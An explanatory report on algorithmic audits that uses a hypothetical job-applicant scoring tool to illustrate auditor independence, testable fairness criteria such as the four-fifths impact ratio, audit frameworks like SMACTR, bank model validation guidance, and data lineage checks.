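# Internal and third-party algorithmic audits: what they can verify and when independent assurance is needed

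## What an algorithmic audit is and who carries it out

An algorithmic audit assesses an algorithmic system against stated criteria, with the aim of holding someone accountable for the result. These systems score, rank or make decisions. Employers use them to sort job applicants, insurers to set premiums, and US courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. An audit is one way to find out whether a system works and whether it works equally well for everyone, which a person cannot tell from a single score.

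The word "audit" has two established meanings. In social science, an "audit study" is a field experiment in which researchers might, for example, send employers identical job applications under different names and compare the replies. In business, an audit is a broad check of an organisation's records against rules. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), a guide to the terms by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that people who call for algorithm audits may mean either one, so some expect a test of a single hypothesis and others a full inspection. Legal provisions on audits may also refer to different things, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, from a company's assessment of itself to a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. "Assurance" is used inconsistently too. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*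 (2026) uses it for tests of the technology combined with checks on the organisation's processes, while accountants use it for an auditor's stated conclusion and the confidence behind it. The accountants' meaning is more exact and the better one to keep.

### An example: a tool that scores job applicants

Suppose a software company (the provider) sells an employer (the deployer) a tool that screens job applications. To build the tool, the provider collected records of several thousand people its clients had hired, each marked with whether the person did well in the job. These records are the training data. A computer program searched them for patterns and produced a model, a mathematical function that takes the details of an application and returns a numerical score. The employer picks a threshold, say 60 out of 100, and its recruiters see only the applicants who reach it.

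*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which proposes a way to audit such systems, states that an applicant passes if *s*(*x*) ≥ *τ*, where *s* is the scorer, *x* is the application and *τ* is the threshold. An auditor has to look at both the scorer, which comes out of training, and the threshold, which somebody chooses and can quickly change.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply and 300 of them could do the job well. The tool passes 250 people, of whom 200 are suitable. The 50 unsuitable applicants it passes are false positives, and the 100 suitable applicants it rejects are false negatives. The tool is right in 85% of its decisions, even though it rejects a third of the suitable applicants. Raising the threshold would tend to reduce false positives and increase false negatives.

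In hiring, a false positive mostly harms the employer, while a false negative harms the applicant. False negatives are also harder to count, because the employer finds out how its recruits turn out but usually learns nothing about the people it rejected. With a score that predicts reoffending, a false positive harms the defendant, because "positive" means a prediction of crime. The investigative newsroom ProPublica showed that one such score, sold by the company Northpointe, falsely flagged Black defendants at a higher rate than white ones. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field by Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, recounts the case.

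### The parts of an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as "any independent assessment of an identified audit target" through "an evaluation of articulated expectations", with "the implicit or explicit objective of accountability". *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition and applies it to the checks US forensic laboratories run on DNA-analysis software before using it in criminal cases. In practical terms, an audit under this definition has six parts: a system, a criterion, evidence, a judgement, a report, and someone who can act on the report.

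An audit has to examine a specific system. Birhane and colleagues exclude studies of hypothetical models that researchers train themselves, but they accept a widely used open-source program as a stand-in for a closed product. For example, one audit of Proctorio, a commercial product, tested OpenCV, the open-source software that Proctorio is built on. For the hiring tool, the system is a particular version of the model and the threshold that a particular employer has set. An auditor who tests the tool at a threshold of 60 learns rather little about how it works for an employer who uses 75.

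The criterion may be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as precise as a numerical threshold. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) draw on their own audits of hiring tools to argue that a criterion must let the auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can obtain. "Women pass at no less than four-fifths of the rate at which men pass" meets that standard, even if one disputes the four-fifths threshold, while "the tool treats men and women fairly" does not.

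Evidence can be the tool's outputs, its code, the training records, internal documents or interviews with staff. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* describes one way to produce evidence. The auditor takes an application, changes protected attributes such as sex to those of the privileged group, scores it again, and flags the decision if the new score falls on the other side of the threshold. The flag is only evidence, and the auditor must still compare the evidence with the criterion to decide whether the tool meets it.

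Many technical studies lack the report and someone who can act on it. Jin and colleagues insist that, beyond a thorough performance analysis, an audit requires the audited organisation to face consequences or otherwise have to act on the findings. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) makes a similar point, that the auditor should be able to say at the start why the system is being assessed and to what end. The person who can act may be a regulator, or it may be the company itself, under public scrutiny. In the Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and found that it misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women most often. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test a year later, all three companies had released new versions, and the Ada Lovelace Institute reports that the error rate for that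 group had fallen by 17.7–30.4%.

Birhane and colleagues found that only a subset of AI audit studies lead to the accountability they aim for. They count work as an audit if accountability is an objective, even an implicit one, so a report that had no effect would still qualify. A weak audit can do harm by lending credibility to a bad system, which critics call audit washing.

### First, second and third parties

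Many definitions of an audit include independence. Birhane and colleagues require independence only from the team that engineered the system, so a company can audit itself if its auditors are not on that team.

The older scheme comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026 final draft) sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party or internal audit, the organisation audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or another interested party audits the organisation, as when the employer examines the hiring tool before buying it. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent auditing organisation, such as a certification body, or a government agency.

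Writers on AI often use the same terms differently. Costanza-Chock and colleagues classify auditors by their contractual ties to the audit target. Internal teams are first parties, contractors are second parties, and only people with no contractual tie are third parties. Birhane and colleagues go further and call any auditor with a contract "internal". The table applies the three schemes to the hiring tool.

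| Who audits the provider's tool | ISO | Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own audit staff | First-party | First-party | Internal |
| An independent firm that the provider pays for a verdict | Third-party | Second-party | Internal |
| A regulator | Third-party | Third-party | External |
| Journalists or academics with no contract | No explicit category | Third-party | External |

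The second row causes most of the confusion. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Working it out* describes the auditors under that law as second parties, but Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe the same audits as third-party, which fits poorly with their own definition. ISO's labels are preferable because they treat payment as a separate question. Under those labels, a third-party auditor is a body outside the audited organisation and its customers and suppliers, whoever pays it. The audited organisation usually pays, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which ranks that arrangement below one in which somebody else appoints and pays the auditor and the auditor has enforceable rights of access. Lam and colleagues accept payment by the audited organisation if there are rigorous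 safeguards against conflicts of interest.

Auditors tend to see less of a system the further they are from the company being audited. Internal auditors can in principle read the code, query the training data and talk to the engineers. They are also well placed to get problems fixed, but their employers rarely publish what they find. In a partial exception, it became public in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Outsiders with no contract can mostly see only the inputs and outputs, as any user can, so their work is called black-box testing.

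Paid outside auditors fall in between, and two audits of hiring tools in the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues show how awkward this position can be. The screening company pymetrics let academic auditors examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data. Several pymetrics employees co-authored the resulting paper, which pymetrics funded, and researchers objected in an open letter when the company marketed it as a "third-party audit". HireVue, another screening company, hired the audit firm ORCAA, which reviewed documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. The auditors had inside access in both cases, but outsiders questioned how the companies used their work.

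Even paid auditors may not get the information they need. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists lack of information among the main obstacles for British assurance providers, whose clients may withhold it to protect commercial confidentiality. It puts the number of companies in the British AI assurance market at over 524, relatively few of them third-party firms.

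### Evaluations, impact assessments, certificates and inspections

Several other activities resemble audits. The most similar is the benchmark evaluation, in which someone runs a model on a fixed set of test questions and records how many it gets right. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system's properties, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit may include both. A benchmark result becomes audit evidence once there is a criterion to compare it with and someone who must respond.

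A benchmark also usually tests only the model, while the harm may come from what surrounds it. In aerospace, auditors have to test for a fault at the level where it occurs, which may be the whole system. For the hiring tool, the system includes the threshold, the software that reads the CVs, and the recruiter, who may or may not consider anything beyond the score. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for AI audits with this wider scope. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58, nearly two-thirds of which conceptualise or propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one.

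An impact assessment is an open-ended study of how a system might affect people. The system's creators or buyers typically carry it out themselves before putting the system into use, and it produces something like a ranked list of risks. Lam and colleagues contrast this with an external audit, which has to produce a determination, such as pass or fail, that others can act on.

An audit can lead to certification. A certification body audits against a standard and, if satisfied, issues a certificate, which is about as reliable as the audit behind it. An accreditation body checks that certifiers and testers are competent and impartial. In Britain that body is UKAS. When the UK government surveyed existing certificates of competence in AI assurance in 2025, it found none from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

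ISO counts a regulator's inspection as a third-party audit, but legal power distinguishes it from other such audits. Where statute allows, a regulator can demand documents that a hired auditor would have to negotiate for, and can penalise the company afterwards. Inspections also tend to be broader than bias audits, covering the organisation around the system as well as the system's inputs and outputs.

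### How sure the auditor is

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial accounts. An auditor who gives *reasonable* assurance has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion, for example that the tool meets the criterion. An auditor who gives *limited* assurance has done less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the tool does not meet the criterion.

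"We found no evidence of bias" can be a much weaker finding than "the tool meets the criterion," though a quick reader may confuse the two. At the lowest of the four audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, the auditor typically spends a few weeks on one system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. Such an audit can catch glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation, but not intentional concealment.

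### Three questions for the hiring tool

An auditor of the hiring tool needs to know where its data came from, how it treats different subgroups of applicants, and whether its performance will last. The auditor checks records of whose applications went into the training data, who labelled them, and which version of the model came out. To see how the tool treats subgroups, the auditor compares their pass rates and error rates. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that a test that finds no gender discrimination does not rule out other forms of discrimination. The tool's performance may not last because applicants, jobs and software all change after the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that for the most advanced AI systems, a conclusion that was accurate when the auditor reached it may mislead within days or weeks.

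In practice the three overlap. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an insurance agency whose customers complain about high premiums. The auditor submits test applications and finds that people in certain parts of town consistently get higher quotes. Inputs and outputs are enough to show this gap, but the auditor can find the cause only after the agency opens its systems. The cause is old training data, from a time when those neighbourhoods had unusually many young drivers and more reported accidents. The same audit therefore covers a gap between groups, the history of the data, and the effect of time passing.

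## How an audit is designed: from a claim to a test and a verdict

Suppose the company that sells the hiring tool says on its website that the tool is fair. An auditor cannot test that claim as it stands, because it does not specify which version of the tool or which applicants it covers, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what fairness requires. Designing an audit largely means replacing such a claim with one that evidence could prove wrong.

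### Turning "the tool is fair" into a testable claim

The auditor first specifies which system to audit, in this case version 3.2 of the model with the threshold at 60, as one employer used it. If the employer also ran version 3.1 for part of the year, the auditor has to separate the two sets of records or audit both versions.

The auditor then has to choose a measure of "fair". It could mean that women and men pass at similar rates, or that the tool wrongly rejects suitable women no more often than suitable men, and experts disagree about which measure is right. Suppose this audit uses pass rates. A group's selection rate is the share of that group that the tool passes. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the group that passes most often. The ratio is 1 when the groups pass equally often and falls as the gap widens.

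Someone also has to decide what counts as being selected, such as reaching a score of 60, getting an interview or getting the job. Lam and colleagues require the audited organisation to justify its choice. They imagine a tool that lists candidates over several pages, where recruiters are much more likely to contact people on the first page. Counting everyone on the list as selected would miss the disadvantage of appearing on a later page.

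No real tool will pass two groups at exactly the same rate, so the auditor needs a tolerance. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) ask how close to parity a system must come to be acceptable. They give no figure, but note that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk and think ethical standards could develop in a similar way. US employment audits usually use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method disadvantages a group. The auditor should set the tolerance before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to choose one that the tool already meets.

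That leaves the population and the evidence. The population might be everyone who applied to the employer in the first half of 2026, and the evidence the tool's log of scores, matched with the sex that applicants gave on the form. Some applicants will have left that question blank, and the auditor must decide in advance how to treat them. The claim now reads:

> Among people who applied to this employer between 1 January and 30 June 2026 and gave their sex as female or male, version 3.2 of the tool, with the threshold at 60, had an impact ratio of at least 0.80.

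The impact ratio always compares the lower pass rate with the higher one, so it captures a disparity against either women or men. By contrast, a claim that women pass at no less than 0.80 times the men's rate would hold even for a tool that passed women twice as often as men.

Running the test is quick once the data are in order. Suppose 600 men and 400 women applied, and the tool passed 165 of the men and 85 of the women. The selection rates are 165/600 = 27.5% and 85/400 = 21.25%, so the impact ratio is 21.25/27.5 ≈ 0.77. This is below 0.80, so the claim is false. If three more women had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the claim true, so a careful auditor would also report how much of the gap could be due to chance.

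Sometimes the right verdict is that the auditor cannot tell whether the claim is true. If the employer had deleted its logs, the auditor should report this verdict so that nobody mistakes a lack of evidence for a good result.

The auditor also has to state the limits of the verdict. This one covers one employer, one threshold and one comparison. It doesn't show how the tool treats Black women or older men, or whether the women it rejected could have done the job. The verdict also needs a stated expiry date, perhaps after a year, or sooner if the provider changes the model or the employer moves the threshold.

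### Claims that an auditor cannot test

Providers and their customers often make claims that sound checkable but are not. The table lists some typical claims about the hiring tool, each with a narrower claim that an auditor could test instead.

| Wording | Why no test can settle it | A claim that an auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| "The tool is free of bias" | No set of tests covers every group and every kind of bias | In the first half of 2026, no racial group with at least 100 applicants had an impact ratio below 0.80 |
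| "We test the tool regularly" | It gives no interval, no test and no pass mark | The provider calculated impact ratios for sex and race in every quarter of 2026 and kept the results |
| "The tool finds the best candidates" | The employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done | At least 80% of the people hired through the tool in 2025 passed their six-month review |
| "The tool follows best practice" | Different experts would list different practices | The provider completed a written assessment of bias risks before it released version 3.2 |

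The claims in the last column cover much less than the ones they replace. A provider could meet the quarterly testing claim and ignore everything the tests found. A tool that picked applicants at random would probably pass an impact-ratio test but would be useless to the employer. Criteria therefore need to be more than precise. Lam and colleagues point out that under ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard for assurance work, criteria should also be relevant and complete. An auditor will usually need several narrow claims to cover what one vague claim seemed to cover.

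### SMACTR: an internal audit during development

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed an internal audit that runs while a product is in development. They named it SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents or records, called artifacts, which together make up the audit report.

| Stage | What happens | Main documents |
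|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors review what the product is for and whom it might harm | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Auditors find out who built what, interview them and start listing possible failures | Map of the people involved; overview of the system and its development; interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Auditors gather the development records and look for gaps | Checklist of required records; model cards; datasheets |
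| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results; chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on fixes with the engineers | Final risk analysis; plan for fixing problems; design history file; summary report |

Several of these documents come from other industries. The list of possible failures follows a method from safety engineering called failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers examine how a design could fail and what would follow. The design history file comes from medical devices, whose makers must keep a record of each stage of development. A datasheet describes how a dataset was collected, and a model card describes what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups. The auditors make the risk chart by combining how likely a failure is,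 based on their tests, with how severe it would be, based on the social impact assessment and the interviews.

Raji and colleagues work through two invented projects. In one, a client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. The mapping stage shows that the booth may not work for some autistic people, or for people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less common. The datasheet shows that 77.8% of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger. After testing, the company might retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on.

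The other client wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false positive may separate a family that could have recovered, and a false negative may leave a child injured or dead. Here the audit may lead the company to delay or cancel the project.

Both projects are imaginary, so they illustrate how SMACTR ought to work but provide no evidence that it does. Under SMACTR, auditors measure a product against the company's own AI principles, because universal standards do not exist. A principle such as "justice, fairness and non-discrimination" is no easier to test than "the tool is fair", so the auditors still have to supply the metric and the tolerance.

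When records are missing, Raji and colleagues allow auditors to make the product team write them retrospectively, or to write the records themselves. That may be the only practical option, but auditors who write the records will later rely on their own work as evidence.

### The criterion audit

An outsider who wants to know whether a tool complies with a law needs a firmer verdict than SMACTR gives. Lam and colleagues designed the criterion audit to provide one. In this audit, an independent external auditor decides whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard, using criteria that anyone can read.

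The auditor first learns how the system works, through a questionnaire or interviews. The audited organisation then submits documents as evidence for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. Next, the auditor checks that the evidence is truthful, for example by reading communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. The published report must state whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. The organisation may review the report before publication, but only to correct factual errors and important omissions. Finally, the system gets a certificate that records whether it passed.

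Much of this comes from financial auditing. A company prepares its own accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on them so that investors, lenders and regulators can rely on them. Lam and colleagues adopt that division of labour, along with accountants' rules on what counts as sufficient evidence and the idea that auditors need training in audit procedure as well as in the subject. They also adapt accountants' distinction between direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, and indirect verification, in which the organisation tests it and the auditor checks the results and the procedures behind them. They think direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping, while indirect verification is more efficient for organisations that have many algorithms and their own audit team. AI auditing lacks the widely accepted standards that financial auditing has, so they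 could not borrow that part of the model.

For New York City's law on hiring tools, Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for indirect verification. Eight concern the analysis of selection rates, which is all the law explicitly requires. They added three on governance and three on risk assessment because they believe statistics alone do not capture how a tool can discriminate. Some of the additions are easy to check, such as the requirement that somebody in the organisation be accountable for the risk of bias. A more detailed criterion requires that person to have influence over changes to the product. Other additions depend heavily on the auditor's judgement, such as the requirement that the risk assessment show "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks".

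The criteria require the organisation to define its groups, disclose its impact ratios and follow federal guidelines when it calculates statistical significance. None of the 14 criteria, as worded, sets a minimum impact ratio, so a provider could apparently disclose a ratio of 0.5, with all the calculations in order, and pass. A pass means that the organisation has analysed and managed the risk of bias properly, but a job applicant who hears that a tool "passed its bias audit" will probably assume that the tool is unbiased.

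### A prototype for third-party assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further towards auditing the organisation. The team set five requirements for an assurance process. It should examine both how people built a system and the outcome. It should cover every stage from the first idea to monitoring, and everyone involved, including the people the system affects. It should give assessors clear instructions and the organisation concrete recommendations. There should also be evidence that the process is usable and effective. About two-thirds of existing tools for responsible AI lack even suggestive evidence of that kind, according to earlier research the team cites.

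The assessor first identifies who filled each of six roles, such as leader, developer and end-user. A chart of responsibilities shows which stages to ask each person about. After interviewing them and collecting data, code and documents, the assessor grades the system on a long list of topics, giving each topic one grade for process and another for outcome. The grades run from "lagging" through "basic" and "intermediate" to "industry-leading". The description of the next grade up also serves as a recommendation.

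The assessor then gives the system as a whole one of four verdicts. From lowest to highest, they are that the assessor did not have enough access to evaluate the system, that it falls short of baseline expectations, that it meets them without evidence of best practice, and that it meets best practice. A separate verdict for inadequate access is useful because it prevents an organisation from getting a clean report by withholding evidence.

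The team tried the prototype on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already dropped it. The team interviewed four employees who had worked on it. The other was a tool, still in testing, to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. For that system, the team interviewed seven people. They also showed the prototype to six experts in a ten-minute presentation and asked what they thought.

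The interviews revealed problems that a test of outputs would have missed. The firm had built the tagging tool largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was technically feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the tool's intended users, and one of its designers described the work as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know how the tool affected the people it was meant to help, but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, so some knowledge of its early stages was lost. The researchers concluded that if an organisation can afford only one assessment, an early one may be the most valuable.

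The experts found the prototype comprehensive and mostly easy to learn, but they disagreed about how easily assessors might make mistakes with it. One expert thought it was too high-level, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Some people interviewed about the two systems, especially those without a technical background, struggled with the questions.

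The team acknowledges that this evidence is thin. They did not collect data, performance results or documentation from either system, so the trials hardly tested the half of the prototype that grades outcomes. They interviewed nobody from the communities that the systems affected. The tagging tool was also a weak test of the finished prototype because the team had already used it in developing the prototype. The trials do show that interviews can uncover why a project went wrong. It is not yet known whether two assessors would give the same system the same grade, or whether an organisation that followed the recommendations would end up with a better system.

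### Model validation in banks

Banks have much longer experience of checking their own models, which they use to approve loans, value investments and estimate losses. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published guidance for examining credit-scoring models in 1997 and guidance on validating models in 2000. Validation means checking that a model works as intended, and it is effectively an internal audit. Banks, however, use the term "internal audit" for a separate department that checks, among other things, whether the validation is rigorous.

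Validators once had little power. According to *The beginning of the end for footloose modelling*, an article in the trade press, banks had only a handful of them, and traders often controlled the models they used. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, said that validators should generally be people who had not developed the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent person reviewed it critically. The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed and objective people who can get the model changed.

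Validation under SR 11-7 had three main elements. To evaluate conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design and the evidence for its assumptions. If a credit model gives lower scores to people who have recently moved house, for example, a validator might ask what evidence links moving to missed payments, and whether it still holds. In outcomes analysis, validators compare the model's predictions with what happened, using data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. If the model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 5% did, the validators check whether the difference exceeds a limit that the bank set beforehand. If the model consistently misses by more than the limit, the bank should adjust or rebuild it. Ongoing monitoring checks whether changes in products, clients or markets have made the model unsuitable. SR 11-7 also called for banks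 to review each model at least once a year.

An auditor could examine the hiring tool in much the same way. Outcomes analysis would leave out rejected applicants, just as it leaves out people who were denied loans.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and the three elements of validation, and expects validation generally to come before a model's first use. It is looser in that it is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, sets no minimum frequency for reviews, and states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it.

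The new guidance also treats independence differently. It still calls for challengers to have "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", but it has no equivalent of the sentence about validators with no stake in the result. It says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management. This is partly right, since a separate department can do poor work. But an outsider can check fairly easily whether the validators report to the people who built the model, while it is much harder to check whether their review was rigorous.

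SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, said the agencies would soon ask for information about how banks use AI. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for such systems, which it calls "super intelligence". Under the framework, uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. The framework sets no enforceable requirements for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

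### The case for and against internal audit

The best argument for internal audit is that it can happen before launch. Raji and colleagues observe that external audits tend to happen after a system's launch, when it may already have harmed people. Internal auditors can use their access to the code and data while the designers can still change the system easily. Someone with that access might have stopped the tagging tool early, for example.

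Internal auditors' power to stop a release varies by company. In SMACTR, their findings inform the decision, but the company's leaders make it. Both versions of the bank regulators' guidance say that effective challenge requires influence as well as expertise. An internal auditor whom managers can overrule without giving a reason has much less influence than one whose approval the company needs before launch.

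The main argument against internal audit is that the auditors work for the company they are auditing. Raji and colleagues accept that this makes objectivity difficult, and warn that audits can become a way to manage the company's reputation. They see internal audit as one part of a larger system of checks. Because companies rarely publish the results, outsiders usually cannot tell which tests the auditors ran or what they left out. Hiring an outside auditor does not necessarily solve this. Lam and colleagues note that most audits remain unpublished, often under confidentiality agreements with clients.

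Internal audit is therefore useful for finding and fixing problems, but it is a poor basis for asking outsiders to trust a system. The same evidence can serve both purposes. Under indirect verification, the external auditor checks the internal team's test results and risk analyses. However, an auditor who only reads the internal team's work may never notice that the team left out a test. The auditor can reduce that risk by also running at least a few tests directly, on groups or periods that the internal team did not choose.

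## Checking data lineage

The provider trained the hiring tool on records of people its clients had hired. The tool's data lineage shows where those records came from, how the provider processed them, and which version of the model they went into. Auditors check lineage because many of a model's faults start in its data, and because a provider may misdescribe that data, deliberately or by mistake.

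### The chain from source to deployed version

| Stage | What the auditor asks about the hiring tool | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Which clients supplied records, for which jobs and years? | Contracts; the clients' own files |
| Permission to use | Did the clients and the law allow the provider to train on them? | Contracts, licences, privacy notices |
| Collection | Did the provider take every record or only some? | Export settings; transfer logs |
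| Labelling | Who decided that a person "did well", and by what rule? | Labelling instructions; review forms |
| Cleaning | Which rows did the provider delete, correct or fill in? | Cleaning scripts; row counts |
| Splitting | Does anybody appear in both the training data and the test data? | Record numbers in both files |
| Training run | Which files, code and settings produced the model? | Training log |
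| Deployed version | Do employers use the model that came out of that run? | The model file in use |

A fault at one stage carries through to the later ones. For example, if the provider fails to remove duplicates before splitting the data, some people end up in both the training and test files. The test then overstates the tool's performance because the tool was trained on some of the same records.

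Most of these questions also appear in some form in *Checklist for AI Auditing*, which Galdon Clavell (2023) wrote for the European Data Protection Board, the body that coordinates the EU's privacy regulators. The checklist also covers whether the provider keeps a sample of its training data for auditors. Privacy law limits how long a company may keep personal data, so a provider that hasn't planned to keep a sample may have deleted the data before the audit begins.

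For the hiring tool, permission depends mainly on contracts and privacy law. Permission is harder to establish for data that developers copy from the web. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a large collection of images and text from websites. Owners had signalled restrictions in several ways, including copyright notices, watermarks and data embedded in the image files. Each search method found a set of restricted items that overlapped very little with the others, so an auditor who uses only one method will miss most restricted items.

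### Documents

The weakest evidence is a document the provider wrote. According to *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known format is the datasheet, which covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. A datasheet for the hiring tool might state that clients supplied 6,000 records and that the labels came from managers' six-month reviews. The auditor can then check these claims, but the datasheet doesn't show that they are true.

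Mahari and colleagues, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, found that documentation of this kind is often missing or wrong. They traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections used to fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further. They looked for the licence each dataset's creators had given it and compared it with the licence listed on three websites where developers find datasets.

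| Share of the 1,858 datasets | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site listed no licence | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| The site's entry matched the group's finding | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| The site's entry was too permissive | 29% | 27% | 16% |

The group found licences for all but about 30% of the datasets, so many of the gaps on the websites were avoidable. One common mistake was to treat the licence for a project's code as the licence for its data.

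The last row includes restricted datasets for which the site listed no licence. Going by the group's published counts, the sites listed an overly permissive licence for about 9% of the datasets on GitHub, 16% on Hugging Face and 2% on Papers with Code. Missing licences were therefore a bigger problem than overly permissive ones, at least on GitHub and Papers with Code.

The initiative has since extended its audits to speech and video, and other researchers have studied later stages of the supply chain. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) started with 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% named their training datasets. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models in its audit included the full licence text and required notices, compared with 74.2% of the applications built on them. The low figures are partly due to custom, since 97% of the datasets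 and models kept their licence information in a general description file. They are clearer evidence of missing paperwork than of forbidden use. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) points out that models that disclose their data may follow licences better or worse than those that don't, so the results may not apply to the 93% that don't name their datasets.

### Re-performance

Auditors get stronger evidence by repeating a step themselves, which accountants call re-performance. One method is to trace a sample of records. To trace forwards, the auditor picks records from the clients' original files and looks for them in the training or test data, which reveals any the provider lost. To trace backwards, the auditor picks records from the training data and looks for them in the clients' files, which reveals any the provider altered, invented or took from somewhere else. A thorough auditor does both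 and gets the original files directly from the clients.

A sample of a few hundred records can be enough. If 1% of the records are faulty, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). With a sample of 60, the chance is only about 45%.

The auditor can check that two files are the same by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems, concludes that reliable lineage has to show that the approved data, code, settings and model are the ones in use. Hashes are an easy way to show this, provided that the employer's logs record which version scored each applicant.

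*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers sign a statement listing the datasets, code, software and settings behind a model, and tie it to the hash of the model file. Anyone who downloads the model can then confirm that the statement belongs to that exact file. A signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer could still have been wrong or lying.

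The auditor can also rerun a transformation, such as the cleaning script, on the original files and compare the output with the provider's. Record counts that don't add up are often the first sign that this is necessary.

### An example: 750 missing records

Suppose the datasheet for the hiring tool gives a total of 6,000 records, and the cleaning log lists the removal of 150 duplicates. The auditor expects 5,850 records, but the training file has 4,080 and the test file has 1,020. That makes 5,100, so 750 are missing.

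The auditor reruns the cleaning script and finds a step that nobody recorded in the log, which deletes every row with an empty field. In nearly all of the deleted rows, the empty field is the length of the person's previous job, which some clients left blank for people returning from a career break. The training file doesn't include sex, so the auditor uses the record numbers from the deleted rows to look it up in the clients' files.

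| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from clients | 3,600 | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| After removal of duplicates | 3,510 | 2,340 | 5,850 |
| After deletion of rows with empty fields | 3,360 | 1,740 | 5,100 |

The script deleted the records of 600 women and 150 men, or about 26% of the women and 4% of the men. Women's share of the data fell from 40% to 34%. An auditor who looked only at the totals would have seen a 13% loss and might have accepted it as routine cleaning.

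The provider's own tests could not have revealed the problem, because the test file went through the same script. People with career breaks will still apply for jobs, and the tool will have to process the empty field somehow. It might treat the blank as zero months of experience, for example. Nobody has tested how well it scores these applicants.

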